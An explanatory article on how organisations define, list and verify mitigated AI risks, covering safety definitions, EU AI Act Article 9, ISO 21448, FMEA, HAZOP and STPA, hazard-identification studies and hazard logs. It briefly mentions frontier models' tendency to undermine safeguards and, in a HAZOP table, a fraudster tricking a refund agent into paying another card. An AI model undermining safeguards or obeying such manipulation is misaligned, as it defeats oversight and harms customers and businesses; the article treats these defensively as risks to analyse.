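# Calling an AI system safe because its known risks are mitigated: how organisations document and verify it

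## What it means to call an AI system safe because its known risks are mitigated

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often call a system safe once its developers have identified the ways it could cause harm, reduced those risks and judged the remainder acceptable. The approach comes from safety engineering, which developed around nuclear power, transport and other dangerous industries. It now shapes international standards for automated driving and the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology. Part of its appeal is that outsiders can check the work, because a developer can show them a hazard, the fix for it and the test of the fix. Its weakness is that it covers only the risks somebody thought to list, so a system may have other risks even when every listed one is under control.

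### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes. A patient mentions a severe penicillin allergy and the tool leaves it out. The omission is a *hazard*, a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. *Harm* means injury or damage to people, property or the environment (some laws add damage to fundamental rights). In this case, harm occurs if another doctor later relies on the note, prescribes penicillin and the patient has a violent reaction. Most omissions will hurt nobody, because the patient never needs penicillin or a pharmacist asks about allergies first. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so the hospital has to estimate how often an omission leads to a reaction and how bad the reactions are.

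A *mitigation* makes a harm less likely or less severe. The vendor might program the tool to compare each draft with the allergy list in the patient's record and warn the doctor of any mismatch, which makes an allergic reaction less likely. Keeping adrenaline in every consulting room makes a reaction less severe. Neither measure eliminates the risk, since the allergy may also be missing from the record, and tired doctors click through warnings. The risk that remains is called the *residual risk*. *Verification* means using evidence to check that the warning is in place and works as claimed. The vendor normally keeps a record linking the allergy hazard to the warning and the check.

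A system counts as safe enough if its residual risk is at or below an *acceptance criterion*, a level fixed in advance. A vendor that chose the level after seeing the results could always pass. The hospital might decide that the tool may cause no more allergic reactions than the notes that doctors type themselves. The criterion can be a number or a comparison like this one. A draft standard for driving functions, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives an example of each. The number is a rate of one accident per so many kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. The comparison is between the tug of a lane-keeping system and a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle.

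Every such claim also covers particular users, tasks and surroundings, called its *operating conditions*. A tool that works for English-speaking adults in a quiet room may do much worse on a noisy hospital ward.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Under the most modest definition, the checklist definition, an AI system is safe if the developer has treated every risk on its list. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen describe a similar practice in the car industry. Manufacturers identify hazards, analyse the risk of each and reduce it until no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk, then deem the vehicle safe. The main standard behind this practice, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning vehicle electronics. It does not explicitly require manufacturers to determine the vehicle's total risk or examine how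 the risks of unrelated hazards affect one another. The industry presumes a car is safe once it enters series production and attributes any defect found later to faulty development or manufacturing.

A more demanding definition goes back to William Lowrance's 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk*. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, adapts it to AI by defining safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This definition includes risks that nobody has identified. It can also include the total risk, so twenty hazards that are each tolerable alone may together make a system unsafe.

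The difficulty is now in deciding which risks are "unacceptable". Habli treats acceptability as a social judgement and asks to whom a risk is acceptable, and in light of what other considerations. He wants the people who bear the risk, or trusted representatives such as regulators, to take part in the decision. Benefits also affect the judgement. A hospital short of doctors might accept a note-writing tool that a better-staffed one would refuse, even though the tool poses the same danger to patients in both.

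Under the third definition, a safe system must also leave little uncertainty about harm. Möller, Hansson and Peterson argued for this condition in *Safety is more than the antonym of risk* (2006), and Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), likewise includes uncertainty about our own knowledge in the concept of safety. For example, two note-writing tools might have the same estimated rate of harmful omissions, but the first estimate is based on two million notes from thirty hospitals and the second on three hundred notes from a single clinic. The tools are equally safe if safety depends only on estimated risk, but if it also requires low uncertainty, the second tool cannot yet be called safe.

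In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson starts from decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk, because the probabilities are known. Somebody choosing between two dinner parties faces uncertainty, because the probabilities are unknown and some of the possible outcomes may be too. Engineers face both at once, because they may have good failure rates for some components but have no meaningful probability for a type of failure that nobody has foreseen.

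The builders of the Titanic divided its hull into sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson imagines a new ship with a convincing calculation that it will almost certainly never sink, and a second calculation that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson says a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the outcome would then be disastrous.

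One can agree that ships need lifeboats without agreeing that low uncertainty is part of the definition of safety. Engineers know that they make mistakes and that unlikely events can still happen, which may be reason enough to add a barrier without redefining "safe". The disagreement makes little difference to ship design but matters more when a company has to justify a claim of safety. If safety requires low uncertainty, a vendor that cannot tell how risky its tool is cannot justify calling it safe. Otherwise, the vendor can give its best estimate and state its doubts separately. Habli takes a middle position, leaving uncertainty out of the definition but saying that people should state freedom from unacceptable risk with a degree of confidence.

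A tool can meet the checklist definition of safety and fail the other criteria. Suppose the vendor lists four hazards: missing allergies, wrong doses, notes filed under the wrong patient and leaked recordings. It mitigates each one and verifies the mitigations. The tool also garbles consultations held through an interpreter, sometimes recording "does not take blood thinners" as "takes blood thinners", but the vendor has not listed this hazard. The tool is therefore safe by the checklist definition. It is not free from unacceptable risk, because patients who need an interpreter face a risk that the hospital would reject if it knew how large it was. The tool also fails the uncertainty condition, because the vendor never tested an interpreted consultation and so has no basis for estimating harm to those patients.

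### Koopman's objection

Road vehicle standards use a version of the acceptable-risk definition, in which safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025) thinks this definition requires too little. In his slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, he asks whether the audience would want to eat poison, something non-toxic or something edible. The absence of unreasonable risk corresponds to "non-toxic". He interprets it to mean that a vehicle is not dangerous enough to be recalled, and says acceptable safety requires more.

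Koopman makes the argument behind the slide in his work with Widen. They imagine an automated driving system that halves all road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject that result, despite the lower total, because pedestrians would bear more of the harm. They also cite the recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They argue that even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions, the public would probably still see automated law-breaking as an unreasonable risk.

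Their most telling example is a mitigation that creates a new risk. A robotaxi may stop where it is to avoid a crash when it meets a situation it cannot handle. In San Francisco, stopped and straying robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. The city's responders reported at least 55 incidents, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody proved that any of these incidents injured a person, but delaying fire engines and ambulances is itself dangerous. A developer that thinks of safety mainly as avoiding crashes could still count the stop as a success.

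Koopman and Widen would therefore call a system acceptably safe only if it meets a set of *safety constraints*, which are limits that stakeholders impose on risk or other aspects of the system. These typically include an acceptable level of overall risk. In a companion paper, Koopman and Widen name others, such as not transferring risk onto vulnerable people, not driving negligently and conforming to industry standards. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, summarises the change as a move from optimising risk to satisfying many constraints.

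On paper, the acceptable-risk definition can absorb much of this criticism. Habli's question, acceptable to whom, already allows for the pedestrians' view. So does ISO 26262, which defines a risk as unreasonable when it is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". Koopman and Widen expect this reply. They say that companies whose main concern is compliance have a strong incentive to read a definition in whichever way costs least. This objection is serious wherever a developer judges the risk of its own product. Their alternative can still miss items, since somebody has to write the constraints. But a rule such as "leave the lane for a fire engine with its siren on, whatever the software's estimate of a collision" covers many situations that nobody has thought through one by one.

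### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers have turned these ideas into legal duties. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. This category covers certain uses in fields such as employment, policing and credit, as well as AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026. Paragraph 2 describes a four-step process that runs throughout the system's life.

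Under point (a), the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it as its own, must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. A *reasonably foreseeable risk* is one that a competent developer should have identified, whether or not it did. This step already goes beyond the checklist definition, because a provider cannot reduce its duties by keeping a short list. In its first draft, in 2021, the Commission wrote "foreseeable" without "reasonably". If courts interpret "reasonably" as they often do in negligence law, a provider may stop looking for risks once further searching would cost more than the harm it could expect to prevent.

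Point (b) requires the provider to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a doctor copying the AI-written note into a prescription without reading it. Point (c) adds other risks that show up in data gathered after the system reaches the market. Point (d) requires "appropriate and targeted" measures, but only for the risks identified under point (a).

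Read literally, point (d) leaves a gap for misuse risks. If monitoring reveals a hazard in normal use, the provider now knows of it, so it can enter point (a) on the next round. A hazard that arises only from misuse cannot enter this way, because point (a) covers only the intended purpose. Paragraph 5 narrows the gap. Its rules for choosing measures refer to eliminating or reducing, as far as technically feasible, the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes all four steps. A provider that ignored a misuse risk it had evaluated would have a weak defence, though the drafting gives it an argument.

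Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 further, to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the development or design of the system, or by supplying adequate technical information. For example, hospitals might respond to the note-writing tool by shortening appointments, causing doctors to miss more diagnoses. If neither the tool's design nor its instructions could reasonably change that, Article 9 does not cover the risk, however serious it is.

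Paragraph 5 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, as well as the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The requirement on overall risk matches the definition that Lowrance and Habli defend, and it rules out the argument that many small risks need not be added up. The text does not specify who judges this, but in the first instance it is the provider, which runs the process. The text also sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, although paragraph 8 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand.

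The lack of a numerical threshold for acceptable risk causes the most trouble with fundamental rights. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act puts risks to these rights on a par with risks to safety but sets no number for acceptable bias or intrusion into privacy. Developers make the first choices, and standards bodies and regulators will have to supply the measures over time. Teichmann also reads paragraph 5 as barring providers from deploying a high-risk system whose residual risk stays unacceptable despite state-of-the-art mitigation. That reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 3 when no design could reduce the remaining danger.

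No paragraph limits how uncertain the provider's estimates may be, so a well-founded judgement and a hopeful one can both satisfy the wording. The duties also do not apply yet. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

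### The four classes of ISO 21448

Article 9 mentions "other risks possibly arising" without elaborating. Car engineers have addressed unknown risks more explicitly. ISO 26262 concentrates on faults and assumes that a vehicle is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. That assumption fails for a car that steers by camera and software, because the software can overlook a pedestrian in heavy rain even when nothing is broken. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It lists three example causes of dangerous behaviour without a fault: the system perceives its surroundings wrongly, it handles variation in sensor input or conditions badly, or its decisions differ from what people expect. It adds that all three are relevant to machine learning, the technique of training software on data instead of writing out its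 rules.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the scenario leads to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know of it. The examples below are illustrations, except for the bus, which a robotaxi actually hit after its software tracked only the front half of the bus.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: following a clearly visible lorry on a dry road | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera, as engineers have seen in tests |
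| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd billboard that nobody tested and the software rightly ignores | Area 3: a long bus with a bend in the middle, before anyone has found the problem |

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, explain that developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios (area 2) and bring it to an acceptable level by changing the function. For unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), developers must show through statistics-based testing that the risk is low enough. Reichenbächer and colleagues caution that, in the diagram that usually illustrates the four areas, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A developer could shrink area 3 considerably by discovering a thousand hazardous scenarios that are rare and seldom hurt anyone, while one common and deadly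 scenario remained in it.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the order of work. Engineers specify the function, look for hazards and ask whether each hazard is generally controllable and whether it is generally harmless. Braking for a nonexistent obstacle fails both tests because the car behind may hit the braking car, so it stays in the analysis. The engineers then set acceptance criteria, search for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, modify the function where necessary, and evaluate known scenarios, then unknown ones. For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends methods such as exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring, which includes checking whether its estimate of residual risk was accurate.

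This is a stronger claim than a completed checklist, because the risk from scenarios nobody has identified must also meet the acceptance criterion. The 2023 literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), suggests sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. Koopman and Widen also doubt the standard's assumption that developers can find and mitigate enough scenarios before release, because this may be impossible in practice if most of the danger lies in a very large number of very rare situations.

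### Unlisted and unknown

The four areas do not specify who must know about a risk for it to count as known. An *unlisted risk is* any risk absent from the organisation's list, even if someone elsewhere knows about it. An *unknown risk* is an unlisted risk that nobody has yet identified. If the hospital's interpreters have been complaining for months about garbled notes, the hazard in the earlier example is unlisted but not unknown, and the vendor could have learned of it by asking them. If no one has noticed the problem, asking will not help, and the vendor has to experiment, monitor the tool in use or design it so that failures do less harm.

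Whether a risk is known can also change over time. The ISO draft notes that a gap in a system's specification can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". A claim that all known risks are under control therefore needs a date, because it can become false even if the software doesn't change.

Developers have a reason to blur these categories after an accident, because an unforeseeable event sounds like nobody's fault. In one incident that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her. The robotaxi then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. The company tried to present the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. Koopman and Widen answer that a vehicle should not move off until it has located an injured person it has just struck. The exact chain of events may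 well have been new, but a competent developer could still have listed moving with someone under the vehicle as a hazard.

### Which harms count

An organisation has to decide which outcomes count as harms before it can list risks. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also includes damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. Article 9 includes harm to fundamental rights. If the note-writing tool describes women's pain in more doubtful words than men's, an engineer using the ISO 26262 definition would list that as a risk only after tracing a path to physical injury. Under Article 9, it belongs on the list as possible discrimination, whether or not it could lead to injury.

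Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the range of harms covered by "safe" AI has been growing. They borrow the term *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of ideas such as bullying and trauma. They compare current usage with safety science, which traditionally dealt with harm to human health, property and the environment, and counted only bodily injury or severe psychological damage as harm to health.

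Fearnley and Habli then describe two kinds of creep. Horizontal creep adds new kinds of harm, which they identify as systemic injustices, such as biased hiring and the erosion of democratic institutions, and existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, for instance, listed bias and disruption of the labour market among its concerns. Vertical creep lowers how severe a harm must be to count. Researchers now propose safety tests for a chatbot's effect on its users' emotional wellbeing, which would once have been considered too mild to matter. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology, because a system that converses with millions of people can do kinds of damage that a braking system cannot.

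Their evidence consists of examples they chose from policy papers, research and public debate. They do not measure how common the wider usage has become, and they acknowledge that their baseline is one of several understandings of safety within the older field. Still, the examples show that people now use the word in very different senses, so two vendors may each report that they have mitigated all known risks when one looked only for injuries and the other also looked for discrimination and emotional dependence.

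Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether this broader meaning of safety is progress. It can lead developers to look for harms they used to ignore, and it pushes them to state which harms they have considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 summit that safety now took in "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti objected by asking readers to imagine a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs. Fearnley and Habli also report a worry that once safety includes nearly everything desirable, a company can pass off a general improvement in its model as an improvement in safety.

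## How organisations draw up the list of risks, and how much the lists miss

Once an organisation has decided which harms count, it has to work out how its system could cause them. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They concluded that safety engineering methods could give this work more structure, but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. These methods all require an analyst to examine a system in a fixed order, but they start from different places and so tend to produce different lists of risks.

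### Three methods applied to a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks that the goods have come back and instructs a payment service to send the money. A supervisor must approve any refund above £200.

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts. The analyst lists what each part or step should do, then the ways it could fail. The order lookup, for example, might return the order of another customer with the same name. The analyst notes the effect (a stranger gets the refund), the cause and any control that might catch the failure, such as a nightly comparison of refunds with returns. Severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection each get a score from 1 to 10, and the product of the three is the *risk priority number*. Scores of 6, 3 and 4 give 72, and the team deals with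 the highest numbers first. Failures of very different severity can get the same number. Scores of 9, 2 and 4 also give 72, although the effect is much worse.

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, starts from the intended operation. A team with a mix of expertise writes down the design intent for each part of the process. For the payment step, this might be "pay the customer the price of the returned item, once, to the original card, within five days". The team then applies a set of guide words to each element of the intent and looks for the causes and consequences of every resulting deviation.

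| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The customer gets no refund | The agent takes the request for a general complaint |
| More | The refund exceeds the price | The agent copies an amount from the customer's message |
| Late | The money arrives after five days | The request waits for a supervisor who is on holiday |
| Other than | The money goes to another card | A fraudster tells the agent that the original card has expired |

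Primatech, a process-safety firm, warns that teams will miss scenarios if they do not define the intent fully. For example, if the shop's team leaves out "to the original card", nobody will think to apply "other than" to where the money goes.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) has four steps, which Leveson (2026) sets out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. First, people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to avoid, such as the shop losing money, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as money going out without a valid return. Second, the analysts draw a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. In the shop, managers set the refund policy, the agent instructs the payment service and the service returns confirmations. Third, the analysts consider when it would be dangerous to give each instruction, withhold it,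 mistime it or continue it for the wrong length of time. These dangerous cases are called *unsafe control actions*. Fourth, the analysts work out how each one could come about. A common cause is that the controller, whether a person or a program, has an inaccurate model of the situation.

### A hazard without a failure

Suppose the payment service may take up to sixty seconds to confirm a payment, but the agent has instructions to retry after thirty. If a confirmation takes forty seconds on a busy day, the agent sends the payment instruction again and the customer gets the money twice.

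An analyst using FMEA could easily miss this hazard, because every part met its specification. The service confirmed within its limit and the agent retried on schedule. STPA requires the analyst to consider when "send the refund" would be unsafe, and one obvious answer is "when the refund has already gone out". Searching for causes then leads the analyst to the agent's outdated information about the payment. A HAZOP team might also find the hazard if someone reads "more" as "more than once". FMEA has an advantage when the hazard lies in the details of a single part. An analyst who checks each function of the shop's currency converter is more likely to think of a misplaced decimal point than one who studies a diagram of instructions. A skilled analyst could find either hazard with any of these methods, but the choice of method affects which questions analysts routinely ask.

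Leveson, who developed STPA, describes an accident in which no safety device failed. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. As operators warmed the reactor for a restart, an unexpected chemical reaction produced gas. A protection system closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief valves.

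Designers and operators at Moerdijk had not listed the hazard because they believed the catalyst could not react with the liquid they used for warming. Tests had once shown that the two did not react, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents, without explosions, at other Shell installations.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to analyse

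The shop knows what its refund agent is for, but the company that built the language model inside the agent does not know all the model's uses, since other customers may use it to draft contracts or tutor children. This makes each method harder for the company to apply, because FMEA requires parts with known functions, HAZOP requires a design intent and STPA requires a diagram of what the system controls.

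Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers FMEA unsuitable for AI. The method comes from hardware, where engineers know what each component should do and can measure how often it breaks. Software fails because of design flaws rather than wear, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. In machine learning, engineers can learn less than usual from the design, because it determines how a model learns but not what it learns. They can rarely say what any one of the billions of numbers in a neural network is for, as they could for a brake valve.

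The lack of defined operating conditions is a separate problem. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She considers it intractable to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. She proposes that assessors instead define the operating conditions for each application and repeat the analysis each time. They would go through five categories: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. They would then look for hazards in combinations of these.

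One of Khlaaf's example entries is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples. Another concerns workers who suffer lasting distress from labelling hateful text for training, a hazard that a team looking only at the finished product would probably overlook. The categories make it harder to forget a group of people. But Khlaaf illustrates her proposal without testing it, and leaves estimating likelihoods to later work. Her approach also needs knowledge that is split between organisations. The shop can define the conditions for its refund agent but may know little about the model, while the model's developer doesn't know the shop.

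*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford-led review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), finds little agreed guidance on that division. Producers and users are harder to tell apart in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, because companies adapt each other's models and build them into further products. No standard method exists for listing all the dependencies or deciding who must examine each connection, so two companies' analyses can both miss the same hazard. The review includes identifying complex interactions and unknown risks among the field's open problems.

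They also criticise what AI companies choose to look at. Many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon, and on what it tends to do, such as undermining safeguards. They give less systematic attention to the tools a model can use and the setting in which it works. Most organisations also do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A shop that did the same might study its language model thoroughly but give little thought to the agent's ability to move money.

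STPA handles the lack of stable parts better than FMEA does, because analysts can treat a model as a single box and study the instructions going in and out. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends the method for frontier systems. It argues that nobody can be highly confident in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) without a systematic method. To show that a modest effort can be worthwhile, it cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, that pilot concerned the reliability of a service, and the figure is an estimate of what would have happened. Drawing a model as a box also gives analysts no idea what the model might do in a situation missing from their diagram.

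### How many hazards analysts miss

To measure what a list of risks misses, researchers need a fuller list to compare it with. Nobody has a complete list of hazards for a real system, so every study uses a substitute, and the result depends heavily on which one it uses.

The simplest way to check what a list of risks misses is to compare it with a list from another method. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to a text-to-image system. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who had worked on such systems. They analysed the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with content filters, and a filmmaker's use of the product. FMEA yielded 22, 14 and 11 failure modes respectively, and STPA yielded 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions.

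Both totals are 47, but the lists differ. With both methods, the analysts noticed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and so limit what the system could draw for them. Only STPA led them to the risk that the ethics team sends its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The study cannot show which method misses less. The same researcher led both analyses, so ideas could carry over between them, and Rismani and colleagues did not count the overlap or aim for complete lists. Their results suggest that Khlaaf is too critical of FMEA, at least when analysts apply it to the steps around a model. Rismani and colleagues agree with Khlaaf that the model itself is difficult to break down.

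A second team's list can also serve as the comparison. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the hazard lists of two contractors that Britain's Ministry of Defence paid to design competing versions of the same equipment for a land vehicle. The contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and spent almost equal time on the early safety work. Halfway through, they had listed 45 and 33 hazards, excluding those from optional features that the ministry later dropped. An independent auditor matched only 22 of the 56 different hazards across the two lists. By the end, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards, and a second auditor matched 35 of the 46 different ones.

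Some of the omitted hazards were surprisingly ordinary, such as excessive vibration, which only one contractor listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other did. Differences between the designs explain part of the mismatch. The auditors also had to judge which entries matched, for instance when one contractor wrote "human error" and the other wrote three separate entries about stress, training and manuals. The contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but two hazards were rated negligible by one contractor and catastrophic by the other. Most of the disagreements about severity had a reasonable explanation, such as one design's use of more toxic materials.

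The later agreement does not show that little was missing. Statisticians can estimate the number of missed hazards from such an overlap, but the estimate can be far too low if both teams find the same hazards easy to spot and the same ones hard. These contractors both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they may well have missed the same hazards. At Moerdijk, designers and operators agreed that the catalyst was harmless, and both were wrong.

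The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports closer agreement from experiments at several industrial sites. When pairs of equally expert HAZOP teams examined the same unit, 80% of their findings overlapped, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy gives no underlying data. It considers incomplete scope a much bigger problem than these gaps. In more than 80% of the thousands of studies it has audited, teams had not properly covered start-up, shutdown and other unusual operations, which by its account is when 70–80% of major accidents happen. The shop would make the same mistake if it analysed its refund agent only on a normal day and left out software updates and outages at the payment service.

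Accident records provide a check that does not depend on what a second team thinks of. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged which of the contributing causes HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant. The overall figure was 55%, with 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and 33% for causes in management and information, such as a late message between two teams. These figures may be too high, because the researchers were judging hypothetical analyses and already knew what had gone wrong.

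Caseley and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Suokas, in which the share of hazards a method covered depended on what counted as the full list. HAZOP covered 89% of the hazards within its scope when the full list was everything analysts had found in the experiment, but 71% when the list came from accident reports. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

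Even a very long list of risks can omit one that later contributes to an accident. Leveson describes a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a fertiliser plant where an experienced HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions before opening. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design did not require a gas supply valve to close when a connected reactor shut down. The HAZOP team had missed this flaw, but an STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found it from the original design information, with less than half the people and in less than half the time.

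Leveson calls this the most scientific comparison of the two methods, but it favoured STPA. It used a flaw that the HAZOP team had already missed, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP. A fairer trial would also include accidents that a HAZOP team had anticipated, to see how many of those an STPA team would miss.

Accident records are also incomplete, because they omit failures that have not happened yet. This is a particular problem for new AI systems, which have little history. Ziosi and colleagues add that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour the events that attract the most public attention over the most probable or severe ones.

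### Computers as hazard analysts

Hazard analysis is slow and tiring, and engineers have tried to automate it since the late 1980s. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, review two decades of programs that worked from plant diagrams using rules or past cases. One system cut the time for a study by about half. Reviewers judged only 10–30% of another system's scenarios to be correct and useful. Other developers claimed much better results, but nobody had organised a common test. Trevor Kletz, an engineer present at HAZOP's beginnings, warned in 1997 about hazards that do not appear on any diagram but are known to somebody on the team.

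Language models remove some of the old limits, since they can read manuals and complaints as well as diagrams and can suggest scenarios that nobody wrote a rule for. Kletz's warning still applies, however. A model analysing the refund agent cannot account for the supervisor approving everything on Friday afternoons unless somebody has given it that information.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it identifies include an unrecorded call to the model, a report released while the software's checks still show errors, and a tampered system description that alters the analysis. The paper turns each hazard into a constraint on the tool's design. These constraints make an analysis easier to trace and harder to corrupt, but even a fully recorded analysis can still omit the double refund.

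To find out whether models miss fewer risks than people do, researchers would have to give both the same documents and score their lists against accidents that happened later. Accidents from before the end of a model's training are a poor test, because the model may have been trained on the investigation reports. Models trained on much the same text may also miss the same risks, and comparing their lists would not reveal these.

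### Ready-made catalogues

An organisation can also start with someone else's list. The AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a well-known catalogue of risks, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a companion catalogue of ways to reduce them. Its compilers screened over 12,000 records, asked 104 experts for suggestions and extracted 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents. Users can sort the entries by the risk they address, who should act and when. A refund team with no privacy specialist could use catalogues like these to notice that its own list lacks a basic risk, such as the agent reading out one customer's address to another.

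Catalogues are weaker on hazards that depend on how a particular system's parts work together. The MIT AI Risk Initiative left out documents about a single sector, type of AI system or risk, so specialised advice for shops or hospitals may be missing. The Initiative also cautions that the database shows what people have proposed, not what organisations use or how well the proposals work. Khlaaf objects that general lists of AI harms do not show how a harm would arise in a given system or how probable it is. An entry for "financial loss" would not lead the shop to compare a thirty-second retry with a sixty-second time limit.

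A team may also stop looking for risks because it already has a long list. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett, who recommend risk taxonomies to reduce blind spots but warn that they can give a misleading sense of completeness. This worry is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012) describes a similar problem in the process industry, where a "check the box" mentality towards hazard reviews persists even though accident investigations keep finding hazards that the reviews missed.

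One precaution is to open the catalogue only after the team has finished its own search. Another is for analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated, as Taylor (1981) wanted in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*. The shop's team might record that it had studied wrong and duplicate payments, but not outages, customers who write in Welsh or attempts to trick the agent. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would then know which areas the team had not studied.

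## Written records of risks and mitigations

After listing the hazards, an organisation has to record what it did about each one, how it checked the result and who accepted the remaining risk. Engineers usually call this record a *hazard log* or *risk register*. Auditors, buyers and courts depend on it because they rarely see the work itself.

### One entry, from hazard to review date

The first hazard on the list for the note-writing tool was an allergy missing from the note. A full entry for it might look like this (the details are invented).

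| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-07: the finished note omits a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Cause | The patient mentions the allergy in passing and the model leaves it out of the summary |
| Harm | Another doctor relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction |
| Initial rating | Severity major, likelihood medium |
| Mitigation | M-12: the software compares each draft with the allergy list in the patient's record and warns the doctor of any mismatch |
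| Verification evidence | T-31, on software version 2.6: in 400 scripted consultations, the tool omitted the allergy from 20 drafts, and the warning appeared for 16 of them |
| Residual rating | Severity major, likelihood low; acceptable |
| Owner | The vendor's clinical safety officer, who accepted the residual risk on 3 June 2026 |
| Review date | 3 June 2027, or sooner if the model changes or a hospital reports a missed allergy |

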